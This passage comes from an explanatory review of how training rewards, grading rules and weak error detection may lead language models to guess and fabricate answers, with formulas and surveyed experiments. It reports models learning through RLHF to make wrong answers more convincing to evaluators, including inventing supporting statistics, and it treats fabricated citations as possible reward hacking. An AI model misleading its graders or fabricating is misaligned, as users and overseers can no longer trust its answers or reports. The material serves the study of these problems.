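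*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same pattern on other difficult questions. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam did improve when the researchers made that decision for the models, using the best rule based on their stated confidence. So at least some of the models' confidence ratings were informative, but the models failed to act on them.

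Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot override thousands of training steps that favoured any answer over none. The incentive account predicts this, but the models might also be bad at applying a numerical rule to their own uncertainty. Moon tried to separate the parts of the task, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Yet with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one point. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it.

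Moon then showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At a stated probability of 80%, a model following the rule would answer when the threshold was 0.5 and abstain when it was 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on a smaller version of this test. But their ability to use a stated probability did not carry over to the ordinary test with the "I abstain" line, which gave them no probability. There, raising the threshold increased their abstention by only about three points.

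These are small models, and Kalai and colleagues' frontier models did respond to the threshold. But a poor score under an open rubric has at least two possible causes: training may have taught the model to guess, or it may never have taught the model to use a threshold. Accuracy-only training would plausibly produce both, so the second cause doesn't refute the incentive account, but the scores can't confirm it either. More abstention doesn't prove success, because changing one line of the prompt could turn a model that answers everything into one that answers almost nothing, even if the size of the penalty still had no effect on when it answers.

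The threshold can also be applied outside the model. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted these estimates against known results and released only the answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of questions and was right on 71% of those, whereas the "I abstain" line produced answers to only 7%, and the method scored better overall. But when Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, the set built to include obscure subjects, at a threshold of 0.75 the method did worse than always abstaining.

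### From leaderboards to training

Nobody outside a company can see which scores guided its training, so the link between public benchmarks and private rewards is an inference. The argument is that developers try many versions of a model and keep those that score well, so they end up with the better guessers. OpenAI concedes in its post on the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but says that accuracy leaderboards motivate developers to build models that guess. That is a claim about people and competition, which no theorem about scoring can establish.

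Training can also reward guessing directly. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same flaw as an accuracy test, because guessing is never worse than abstaining. A model trained this way would learn to guess even if every public leaderboard adopted open rubrics, unless developers also changed the reward.

However, accuracy-only grading encourages guessing least on questions the model has almost no chance of getting right, because training can only reinforce a correct guess that actually occurs. If a model writes eight random dates for one unknown birthday, the chance that any of them is right is about 2%. Otherwise, all eight replies score zero, and an algorithm such as GRPO, which compares replies within the group, favours none of them. An "I don't know" among them would also score zero, so the reward doesn't teach the model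 to abstain, but it doesn't directly teach it to invent that date either. Questions where guesses succeed more often could still teach the model a general habit of answering. The scoring rule alone doesn't determine how far that habit spreads, so it needs to be measured across different kinds of question.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing, but do not separate the two by experiment. He tried to do so with 900 questions asking for references that were well known, real but obscure, or nonexistent. A model is unlikely to remember either of the last two kinds, but an honest answer would look different for each. He reasoned that if models fabricate only because they can't retrieve a reference, they should behave much the same on both. If training has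 rewarded fabrication, he expected the increase in fabrication from the base model to the post-trained one to be largest where the incentive to fabricate is strongest.

Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in post-trained ones, but the predicted concentration did not appear, either in the original 12 models or after adding three more. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models. This fits the reward account, but another possible explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions and so supply references when asked. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, and that proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

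In an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues on logic puzzles, models learned to abstain once wrong answers carried a penalty. This supports the claim that the reward affects whether models guess on a task with checkable answers, but we can't tell from it how much of the fabrication in a commercial chatbot comes from its developer's choice of reward.

Three of the OpenAI preprint's four authors, including Kalai, work at OpenAI, and the fourth is at Georgia Tech. That affiliation matters most here because the preprint places much of the responsibility on leaderboards that the whole field shares, although a developer can penalise errors in its own training without waiting for anyone else. The mathematics does not depend on who employs the authors, and anyone can check the benchmark survey against the published rules. The claim that competition forces developers to reward guessing is harder to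 check, and it serves the interests of developers such as OpenAI.

OpenAI's own models suggest that developers face real pressure to favor guessing but can resist it. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini leaves about half of SimpleQA unanswered yet is nearly as accurate as o4-mini, and OpenAI released it while accuracy leaderboards were still the norm. The two-answer fix lowered GPT-5's accuracy by seven points, which a marketing department would find harder to accept. How much accuracy a developer loses by making a model more cautious evidently depends heavily on the method.

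### Users who would rather have an answer

Another objection is that leaderboards merely reflect what people want. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* cites research in which the people who rate replies often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit that preference. Mohamadi and colleagues also warn that training on human preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful. This makes WildBench's low marks for unhelpful replies look less like an oversight. Someone who asks for help and gets "I don't know" has not been helped, and may well try another chatbot. If so, developers would have a commercial reason to train models to answer even if every benchmark changed its scoring rules.

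The objection is reasonable when a model abstains often. Half of all SimpleQA questions is a lot to leave unanswered, and the two-answer fix withheld some correct answers along with the false ones. But people's preferences when comparing two replies are a poor guide to what they would want after learning that one was invented.

A model can avoid a falsehood without refusing to answer. The OpenAI preprint lists hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question as other ways to signal uncertainty. Its example of a less specific answer to a question about a birthday is "Sometime in autumn", which is true and possibly useful. An open rubric's three grades (correct, wrong and "I don't know") don't capture these intermediate replies, a limitation the preprint acknowledges. The rubric doesn't force caution, because evaluators can still ask for the model's best guess by setting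 the threshold to zero.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone brainstorming names for a quiz can tolerate far more errors than a lawyer checking a precedent, but neither is likely to type a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, which vary with the question, the application and the user, and they accept that the stated thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary. A test with open rubrics can therefore reward a model for obeying a threshold, but the model must still judge how careful to be when nobody gives one.

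Moon's results suggest that this may be difficult, at least for small models. With the threshold fixed at 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Telling the model it could abstain, without giving a threshold, produced a rate of 55%. If phrasing has this much influence when the prompt states the stakes, a user who leaves them unstated has little control over whether the model guesses.

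## How much falsehood survives when penalties are weak

A developer can stop rewarding guesses by deducting points for false answers, but the model will probably still fabricate sometimes. The deduction applies only when a grader notices the falsehood. If the grader rarely notices, or if the deduction is small, a model that occasionally fabricates scores almost as well as one that never does.

### A ceiling on surviving falsehood

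Let q be the share of replies that contain a fabrication, d the chance that the grader notices it, and P the points the grader then deducts. Fabrications lower the average score by qdP. Suppose that replacing a fabrication with an honest reply would change the score only by removing this deduction, and that training ends with the average score within e points of the best possible. The loss from fabrications cannot exceed this shortfall, so q can be as high as e/(dP) but no higher.

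In an example with invented values, a grader detects one in five fabrications and deducts one point for each one it detects. If the average score after training is 0.005 points below the maximum, at most 2.5% of replies (0.005 ÷ 0.2) can contain fabrications. The actual rate could be lower, because other faults may account for part of the shortfall. Halving either the detection rate or the deduction doubles the upper limit.

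Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, make a similar argument about a hypothetical AI research assistant. Two AI systems would debate whether an answer is right, and training would reward the one that convinced a judge. Buhl and colleagues argue that near-optimal training would limit mistakes to some fraction of cases but not eliminate them. They consider the remaining mistakes acceptable only where a few bad decisions can do little damage.

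Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out during training, but worry about systematic ones. The same distinction matters for d. If a grader has a 20% chance of catching each fabrication, training discourages all of them to some degree. If it always catches one kind and never catches another, training does not discourage the kind it misses, even if the average detection rate is high.

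### When training stays close to the starting model

In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a second penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two versions give to the same replies. Let b be the strength of this penalty. The best possible trade-off between reward and distance then has an exact solution:

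*odds of a fabricated reply = starting odds × exp(−dP/b)*

The formula follows from a general result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves in an appendix. At the optimum, each reply's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/b). A fabricated reply scores dP points less on average, so its odds are multiplied by exp(−dP/b). In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) derives the equivalent formula for replies that score either one or zero.

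The table applies the formula to a model that starts with fabrications in 30% of its replies, with b = 0.1.

| Expected penalty (dP) | Factor applied to the odds | Fabricated replies at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 29% |

At an expected penalty of 0.02, fabrications lower the starting model's score by only 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 points on average. By Dymetman's formula for the distance, removing them all would add about 0.036 points to the KL penalty. The model with the best overall score therefore keeps most of them.

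These figures assume that the grader is equally likely to detect every fabrication. If it instead detects 40% of one half of the fabrications and none of the other half, d still starts at 0.2, but the optimum at P = 1 is about 18% rather than 5.5%. Nearly all the remaining fabrications are then of the kind the grader never detects.

The result is also very sensitive to b. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a KL penalty of strength 0.001 when training language models on school mathematics. At that strength, the formula leaves almost no fabrications even with an expected penalty of 0.02. However, the numbers are not directly comparable, because algorithms scale rewards and penalties differently. Dymetman also warns that a real network may be unable to represent the optimum, or training may fail to find it. He argues that a very small b tends to push a model towards a handful of replies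 that reliably pass the check.

Many recipes for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards drop the KL penalty, so the formula does not cover them. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning may move far from its starting point anyway. *UloRL* (2025) also leaves it out. But some researchers keep the penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization*, for example, the GRPO algorithm's errors increased during training when rewards were sparse and there was no KL penalty.

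The ceiling e/(dP) still applies without the KL penalty, but training may stop well short of the best score. GRPO learns nothing from a group of replies that all score the same, so it learns little when penalties are rare. Suppose each group has 16 replies, as in *DAPO*, and the grader detects one fabrication in five. When 30% of replies contain a fabrication, about 63% of groups include at least one penalised reply. When 2.5% do, only about 8% of groups include one. Training therefore discourages fabrication less as fabrications become rarer. *DAPO* partly offsets this by discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and sampling more.

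### How often graders notice

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people spotted a model's wrong answers before and after it had this kind of training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, and they were paid more for correct judgments.

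RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. With a reward model trained on general chat preferences, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model trained on judgments of the same task, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, where the reward was passing two simple tests, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Across the three setups, evaluators caught 53–70% of wrong answers before training and 30–52% afterwards. Training can therefore lower d, so a calculation that treats d as fixed is too optimistic.

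The question-answering models tended to invent evidence both before and after RLHF, but evaluators found the evidence invented after RLHF more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause, not reinforcement learning itself. But the models had only 7 billion parameters and the evaluators had limited time, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact rates.

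In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a related weakness in reward models. They gave the models pairs of identical answers, one with a high confidence score and the other with a low one. The models consistently preferred high confidence, even on answers that the original data marked as the worse of two. In the researchers' training runs, standard RLHF generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Retraining the reward model to prefer high confidence only on the better answers reduced the problem. The experiment used explicit ratings such as "Confidence: 9", so it is less direct evidence about a confident tone in ordinary prose.

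Recent measurements of how often graders notice errors vary widely. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT models acting as judges caught 9.3% of the hallucinations in a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the same approach caught 1.6% on a second dataset. The researchers blame a lack of field-specific guidance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues, in which graders correctly identified fewer than 25% of negative cases.

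People can be just as bad at finding hallucinations. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared annotators' marks on medical answers with the decisions of medical experts who adjudicated them. By that standard, AI researchers found 37% of the hallucinations, students 22%, and a group of medical experts 12%.

Other tests found much higher detection rates. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examined answers based on retrieved text, including answers that had adopted a planted false claim. Model judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that gave only the false version and 66.7% of those that gave both the true and false versions. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a majority vote of model judges caught 87% of the faults that researchers had inserted into records of an AI agent's clinical work.

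The next table repeats the first calculation with some of these detection rates, keeping e = 0.005 and P = 1. Developers did not use these graders to train chatbots, and the studies count different kinds of error, so the last column shows only how much the ceiling depends on the grader.

| Grader and material | Errors noticed | Ceiling on fabricated replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT judges, second mental-health dataset | 1.6% | 31% |
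| GPT judges, first mental-health dataset | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Medical experts annotating medical answers | 12% | 4.2% |
| People judging answers after RLHF on general preferences | 29.8% | 1.7% |
| Majority of model judges, clinical faults | 87% | 0.6% |

Much of the variation probably comes from what the grader has to check against. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gave models a full court opinion and asked whether it supported a claim, and most models were right over 90% of the time. But they were worse at noticing missing evidence than contradictions. GLM-4.7, for example, accepted 1.18% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 9.55% of those that did not appear in it. Fabrications often add something that no document mentions, so they tend to be the harder kind of error to catch.

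High averages can also hide the systematic misses that Buhl and colleagues worry about. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, the benchmark's grader caught 91% of the inserted faults, more than the model judges. But it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check, so training against it would not penalize a model for skipping the check.

Tests with planted errors may also overstate how well graders detect errors. In choosing false answers for its test of reward models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that errors language models made naturally were harder to detect than errors they had been told to make.

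### One false claim in a long answer

A grader that detects a falsehood may deduct very little for it. Suppose an answer makes 40 factual claims and its score is the share that are true. One invented claim lowers the score from 1 to 0.975, so P is 0.025. If the grader detects only one in five such claims, the expected penalty is 0.005. Training that ends within 0.005 points of the best score could then leave a fabrication in every reply. Under the KL formula with b = 0.1, that expected penalty would reduce a 30% fabrication rate only to 29%.

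A grader that gives the whole answer a single mark may deduct less than one-fortieth of it for an error. The mark also depends on relevance, clarity and completeness, so one wrong date in an otherwise excellent biography may not change it.

Checking each claim separately makes errors easier to find. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a model judge was right 94% of the time when it assessed individual facts from long answers. But VeriScore, a claim-checking tool, can take several minutes to verify one reply, according to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). The *DAPO* recipe samples 16 replies to each of 512 questions before it updates the model. At three minutes a reply, checking them one after another would take about 410 hours.

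A score based on the proportion of true claims also lets a model dilute its errors. If the answer with 40 claims gains another 40 that are true but irrelevant, one falsehood lowers the score by half as much. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that one such reward rose with the number of true but off-topic claims. For every method that produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained such claims.

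Developers can counter dilution with a stricter penalty for unsupported claims, but answers can then lose detail. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), strict rewards for keeping to the evidence made long answers better supported but less detailed. Rewards based only on a list of what a good answer should contain restored the detail but made the answers less well supported. The experiments used small models, so larger ones may lose less detail.

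### Tolerated and rewarded falsehood

Weak penalties are a different problem from accuracy-only grading, where the scoring rule is at fault and even perfect detection of falsehoods would not help. When the grader penalises falsehood, each fabrication lowers the model's expected score, but some survive because the training signal against them is too weak to remove them.

More training should therefore affect the two problems differently. It brings the model closer to the best score, which lowers the limit on how much falsehood can survive. But if guesses earn more than abstentions, more training makes the model guess more.

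Training on a reward that favors confidence can increase fabrication or reduce it without eliminating it, depending on how well the grader checks. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 points for a confident answer, consistent with the bias Leng and colleagues found, and the expected penalty for a fabrication is 0.02. A confident fabrication then scores 0.03 points more than an honest hedge. With b = 0.1, training would raise the fabrication rate from 30% to about 37%. If better checking raised the expected penalty to 0.2, the same training would lower the rate to about 9%.

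## Experiments on training from human preferences

In theory, RLHF can raise or lower the rate of fabrication, depending on how well the grader checks replies. Several teams have tested this by comparing a model before and after training. In OpenAI's best-known early experiment, the results depended on the kind of falsehood.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example replies, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings by scoring each reply. A reply that scores g points higher than another has a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^−g) of being preferred, which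 is 73% for a difference of one point. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to earn high scores, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The contractors looked for invented content in closed-domain tasks, where a reply should add nothing to the text the user supplied. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's replies and 21% of InstructGPT's. The paper's two examples of such tasks, summarizing a supplied text and answering questions about it, made up only 6.8% of the customer prompts that contractors sorted by type.

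The fall from 41% to 21% includes the effects of both imitation and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post announcing the models, reports the two effects separately, with results combined across model sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content, closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
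| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Replies suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone reduced invented content by about four-fifths, and InstructGPT, the RLHF model, invented content more than twice as often as the supervised model. The post's figure for InstructGPT is lower than the paper's 21%, but both are well above the supervised model's 7.8%. InstructGPT did better on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. It scored about twice as high as either the base model or the supervised model, which scored slightly below the base model.

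The closed-domain figures support some commentators' conclusion that RLHF made hallucination worse, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The supervised model in the table trained on the example replies for 16 passes. Reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, which trained on them for only two passes and also trained on some of GPT-3's original pretraining text. InstructGPT continued to train on that kind of text during reinforcement learning. Some of the gap between the supervised model's 7.8% and InstructGPT's 17.2% may therefore come from weaker imitation of the example replies or from the extra pretraining text. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require the hallucination rate for the two-pass model.

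John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, argued in a 2023 talk that imitation itself encourages hallucination, because contractors write answers using knowledge the model lacks. He thought reinforcement learning could correct this if the reward punished invention more heavily. The table is compatible with his view of imitation. Imitation sharply reduced invention in summarisation, where the model has the facts in front of it, but didn't help on TruthfulQA, which requires answers from memory. The drop of less than two points on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that imitation did harm.

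InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA was not uniform either. Ouyang and colleagues found that their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The test's creators had chosen some questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, but leaving these out reduced the improvement by only a couple of points. When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative replies rather than confident falsehoods. GPT-3 was worse at following this instruction.

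### GPT-4's accuracy and calibration

OpenAI reported another gain on TruthfulQA a year later in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at picking true answers over appealing false ones, but it improved greatly after RLHF. GPT-4 rejected the proverb that you can't teach an old dog new tricks, for example. But when asked for the surname of a musician called Elvis whose father was an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions appeared in the RLHF data, so familiarity with the test may explain part of the gain.

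RLHF does not always improve TruthfulQA scores. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) used a multiple-choice version of the same 817 questions and found that accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and two training algorithms it examined. The fall is probably relative to the starting accuracy, because the paper elsewhere calls the decrease slight. Most of the fall came from supervised fine-tuning. The difference from GPT-4 suggests that the result depends on the model and the training data.

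The same report contains the measurements that Kalai and Vempala reproduced, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. Using part of a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, OpenAI treated the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D as its confidence in that answer, grouped the answers by confidence, and calculated what fraction of each group was right. OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly", but the pretrained and RLHF models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a range of other exams.

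A model can become less calibrated without becoming less accurate. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. Over many such questions, its top answer is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores the top answer 0.2 points higher on average and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1. By the formula for the best trade-off between reward and distance, training multiplies the odds of the top answer by e², or about 7.4. This raises its probability to 92%, but the model's top answer has not changed, so it is still right only 60% of the time.

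This matters for fabrication if a developer uses these probabilities to decide when a model should abstain. In this example, a rule that withholds answers below 75% confidence would have withheld the top answer before training but allowed it afterwards.

The example shows one way calibration could fall, but OpenAI disclosed too little about GPT-4's training to establish whether this was the cause. Poorer calibration also does not prove that GPT-4 fabricated more often, since post-training can reduce falsehoods while worsening calibration.

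### Ranking replies by their accuracy

InstructGPT's contractors ranked replies on overall quality. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues instead sampled several replies to each prompt and used an automatic estimate of truthfulness to choose the preferred reply in each pair. They then trained the model on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to the reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT. DPO needs no separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the starting model.

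Tian and colleagues generated ten short biographies for each of 355 well-known people, using 296 people for training and 59 for testing. They also generated six answers to each of six questions about 200 common medical conditions, and kept 50 conditions for testing. *Ever* (2023), which used their method as a baseline, describes a version that used FActScore, a claim-checking tool, to pick the better text in every possible pair. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 people provide up to 13,320 comparisons without any contractor ranking them.

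Training reduced factual errors in both the biographies and the medical answers. The people and conditions in the tests did not appear in the training examples, so the model cannot have improved by memorising corrections about them. It more likely became better at choosing claims it had learned in pretraining and leaving out doubtful ones. But the experiment used well-known people and common conditions, so it is a weaker guide to obscure subjects, where a model may have few reliable claims to choose from. Also, as described earlier, if a grader scores only the share of claims that are true, a model can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant ones.

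In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues found that training on more factual text can make a model less factual. They had a pretrained model write some biographies from memory and others using retrieved documents. The biographies based on documents were more accurate, but supervised fine-tuning on them produced a less factual model than fine-tuning on those written from memory.

The same thing happened with DPO. Training on biographies the model had written itself, ranked by FActScore, made it more factual than supervised fine-tuning had. But training it to prefer document-based biographies over those written from memory made it hallucinate even more than supervised fine-tuning on the document-based texts had.

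A likely reason is that the retrieved documents supplied facts the model had never learned. Writing later without them, it could reproduce the detailed style of the preferred biographies but not always the facts. Training it to prefer those biographies would also have made it less likely to produce its own versions, including the claims in them that it had learned well. The earlier example of the obscure chemist shows the same problem.

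This problem does not affect every kind of request. In slides on the work, Lin and colleagues contrast requests for facts, such as information about the Commodore 64 computer, with others, such as a question about how a child would feel after falling over. A human-written reply about the child is unlikely to depend on an obscure fact. For the computer, one of the model's own replies, approved by a fact-checker, would be a safer example because it is more likely to contain only what the model can recall.

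### Open recipes

OpenAI published only a few comparisons between stages and said little about how it trained GPT-4. Developers of open models describe their training in more detail, which makes it easier to see what each stage rewarded. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. The developers tested the models with the same evaluations they had used for Tülu 3, an earlier recipe.

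They report that evaluation scores improved notably during RLVR as the training reward rose. The 32-billion-parameter model's training problems were mathematics questions from GSM8K and MATH, and prompts with constraints on the reply. The model was rewarded for correct mathematical answers and for meeting the constraints, but not for recalling facts such as an obscure person's birthday. A rising average score therefore doesn't show whether the model fabricates less, because a large enough improvement in mathematics could offset a small loss of factual accuracy.

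The choice of starting model also matters, because scores can change a lot before post-training begins. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives results for its pretrained models after each of three stages: ordinary pretraining, a shorter stage called midtraining, and training on long texts. Midtraining of the 7-billion-parameter model used about 0.1 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the total up to that point. The table shows how midtraining affected two of the reported scores.

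| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | After pretraining | After midtraining | After training on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a large change | 23.5 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Score with a small change | 64.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 |

Someone who compares the finished assistant with the model at the end of ordinary pretraining might credit RLHF with improvements that came from midtraining. Isolating the effect of RLHF requires testing the model immediately before and after it.

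### What raters could check

The contractors who judged InstructGPT's training outputs could check a summary for invented content by comparing it with the original text. Yet the RLHF model still invented more than the supervised one. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first during training when it conflicted with other aims, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from judgments that gave less weight to truth than the evaluation did.

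Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to the supervised model's overall, even though InstructGPT invented content more often on closed-domain tasks. An extra sentence that makes a summary seem more useful can raise the summary's ranking even if that sentence includes a small invention. The rankings were also noisy. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their preferences with about 72% accuracy. Such noise probably does less harm than a consistent preference for fuller answers.

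Lin and colleagues found that ordinary post-training does not make models more factual and often leads them to state more falsehoods. They attribute this partly to reward functions, which often give higher scores to longer, more detailed replies. Longer replies can contain more fabrications even if each claim is as reliable as before. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, a reply with 10 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and a reply with 20 claims has about a 64% chance.

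These experiments suggest that RLHF reduces errors most reliably when the raters or the grading program can recognise a falsehood and give it enough weight in the ranking. Raters can often recognise common misconceptions, which may be why RLHF improved TruthfulQA scores for both InstructGPT and GPT-4. Automatic fact-checking can also catch errors in biographies and medical answers if the checker has a reliable source. Neither kind of grading necessarily preserves calibration, because a ranking records only which reply is better, not how likely it is to be true. A model can therefore give fewer wrong answers after RLHF while its probabilities become a worse guide to which answers are wrong.

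## Experiments on reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids one weakness of human ratings, because a confident tone can't make a wrong answer pass an automatic check. But it usually gives no credit for "I don't know", so it could make models less willing to abstain and more likely to fabricate. It could also teach them false statements from their own reasoning, or make them reason longer, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, mostly on open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

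### Refusing unanswerable problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer scored one point and any other reply scored zero. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The researchers then gave the models unanswerable questions, which lacked necessary information, contained contradictions or concerned something unknowable.

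Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of math word problems, before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused 1% or less after training. Refusals also fell on the other two sets of unanswerable questions.

One of the problems originally started with a list of consecutive whole numbers beginning at 1. Someone erases one number, the rest average 35 and 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. The altered version doesn't give the starting number, so there are many possible solutions. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

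Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and repeated the training. Only "I don't know" earned the point on these. The last column shows how this affected accuracy on MATH-500, a set of ordinary problems.

| Model | UMWP refusals, ordinary training | UMWP refusals, 10% unanswerable | MATH-500 accuracy, ordinary → 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% → 70% |
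| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% → 70% |

The three larger models ended up refusing far more often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had before any training. The smallest barely changed, and began to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Some models lost more accuracy on other tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy also fell further when a larger share of the training problems were unanswerable. When half were, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems was 25%, compared with 36% when none were.

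The experiment is good evidence that the reward caused the change, because the researchers controlled the training and largely reversed the effect by altering a tenth of the training. The two instruction-tuned models often learned to refuse within the first 50 training steps, probably because they already had some ability to recognise a faulty problem and needed an incentive to use it.

The results are less informative about factual questions. On SelfAware, which includes questions such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals rose from 9% to 99% with the mixed training. But Shi and colleagues tested no answerable factual questions, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. They also counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a model that explained in other words what was missing got no credit.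 About 13% of a sample of the altered problems they checked by hand were faulty, so the training may sometimes have rewarded the model for refusing a problem it could have solved.

### Abstention at each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention on a much wider range of questions. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of the questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and others leave out essential information. For example, a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram can't be answered without the dog's weight. Saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail and pointing out the problem all counted as abstaining. Another language model judged the replies and matched human labels 88% of the time.

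The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could see what each stage changed. The table gives averages across the datasets. Accuracy is measured on answerable questions, and abstention is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention, 70B |
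|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

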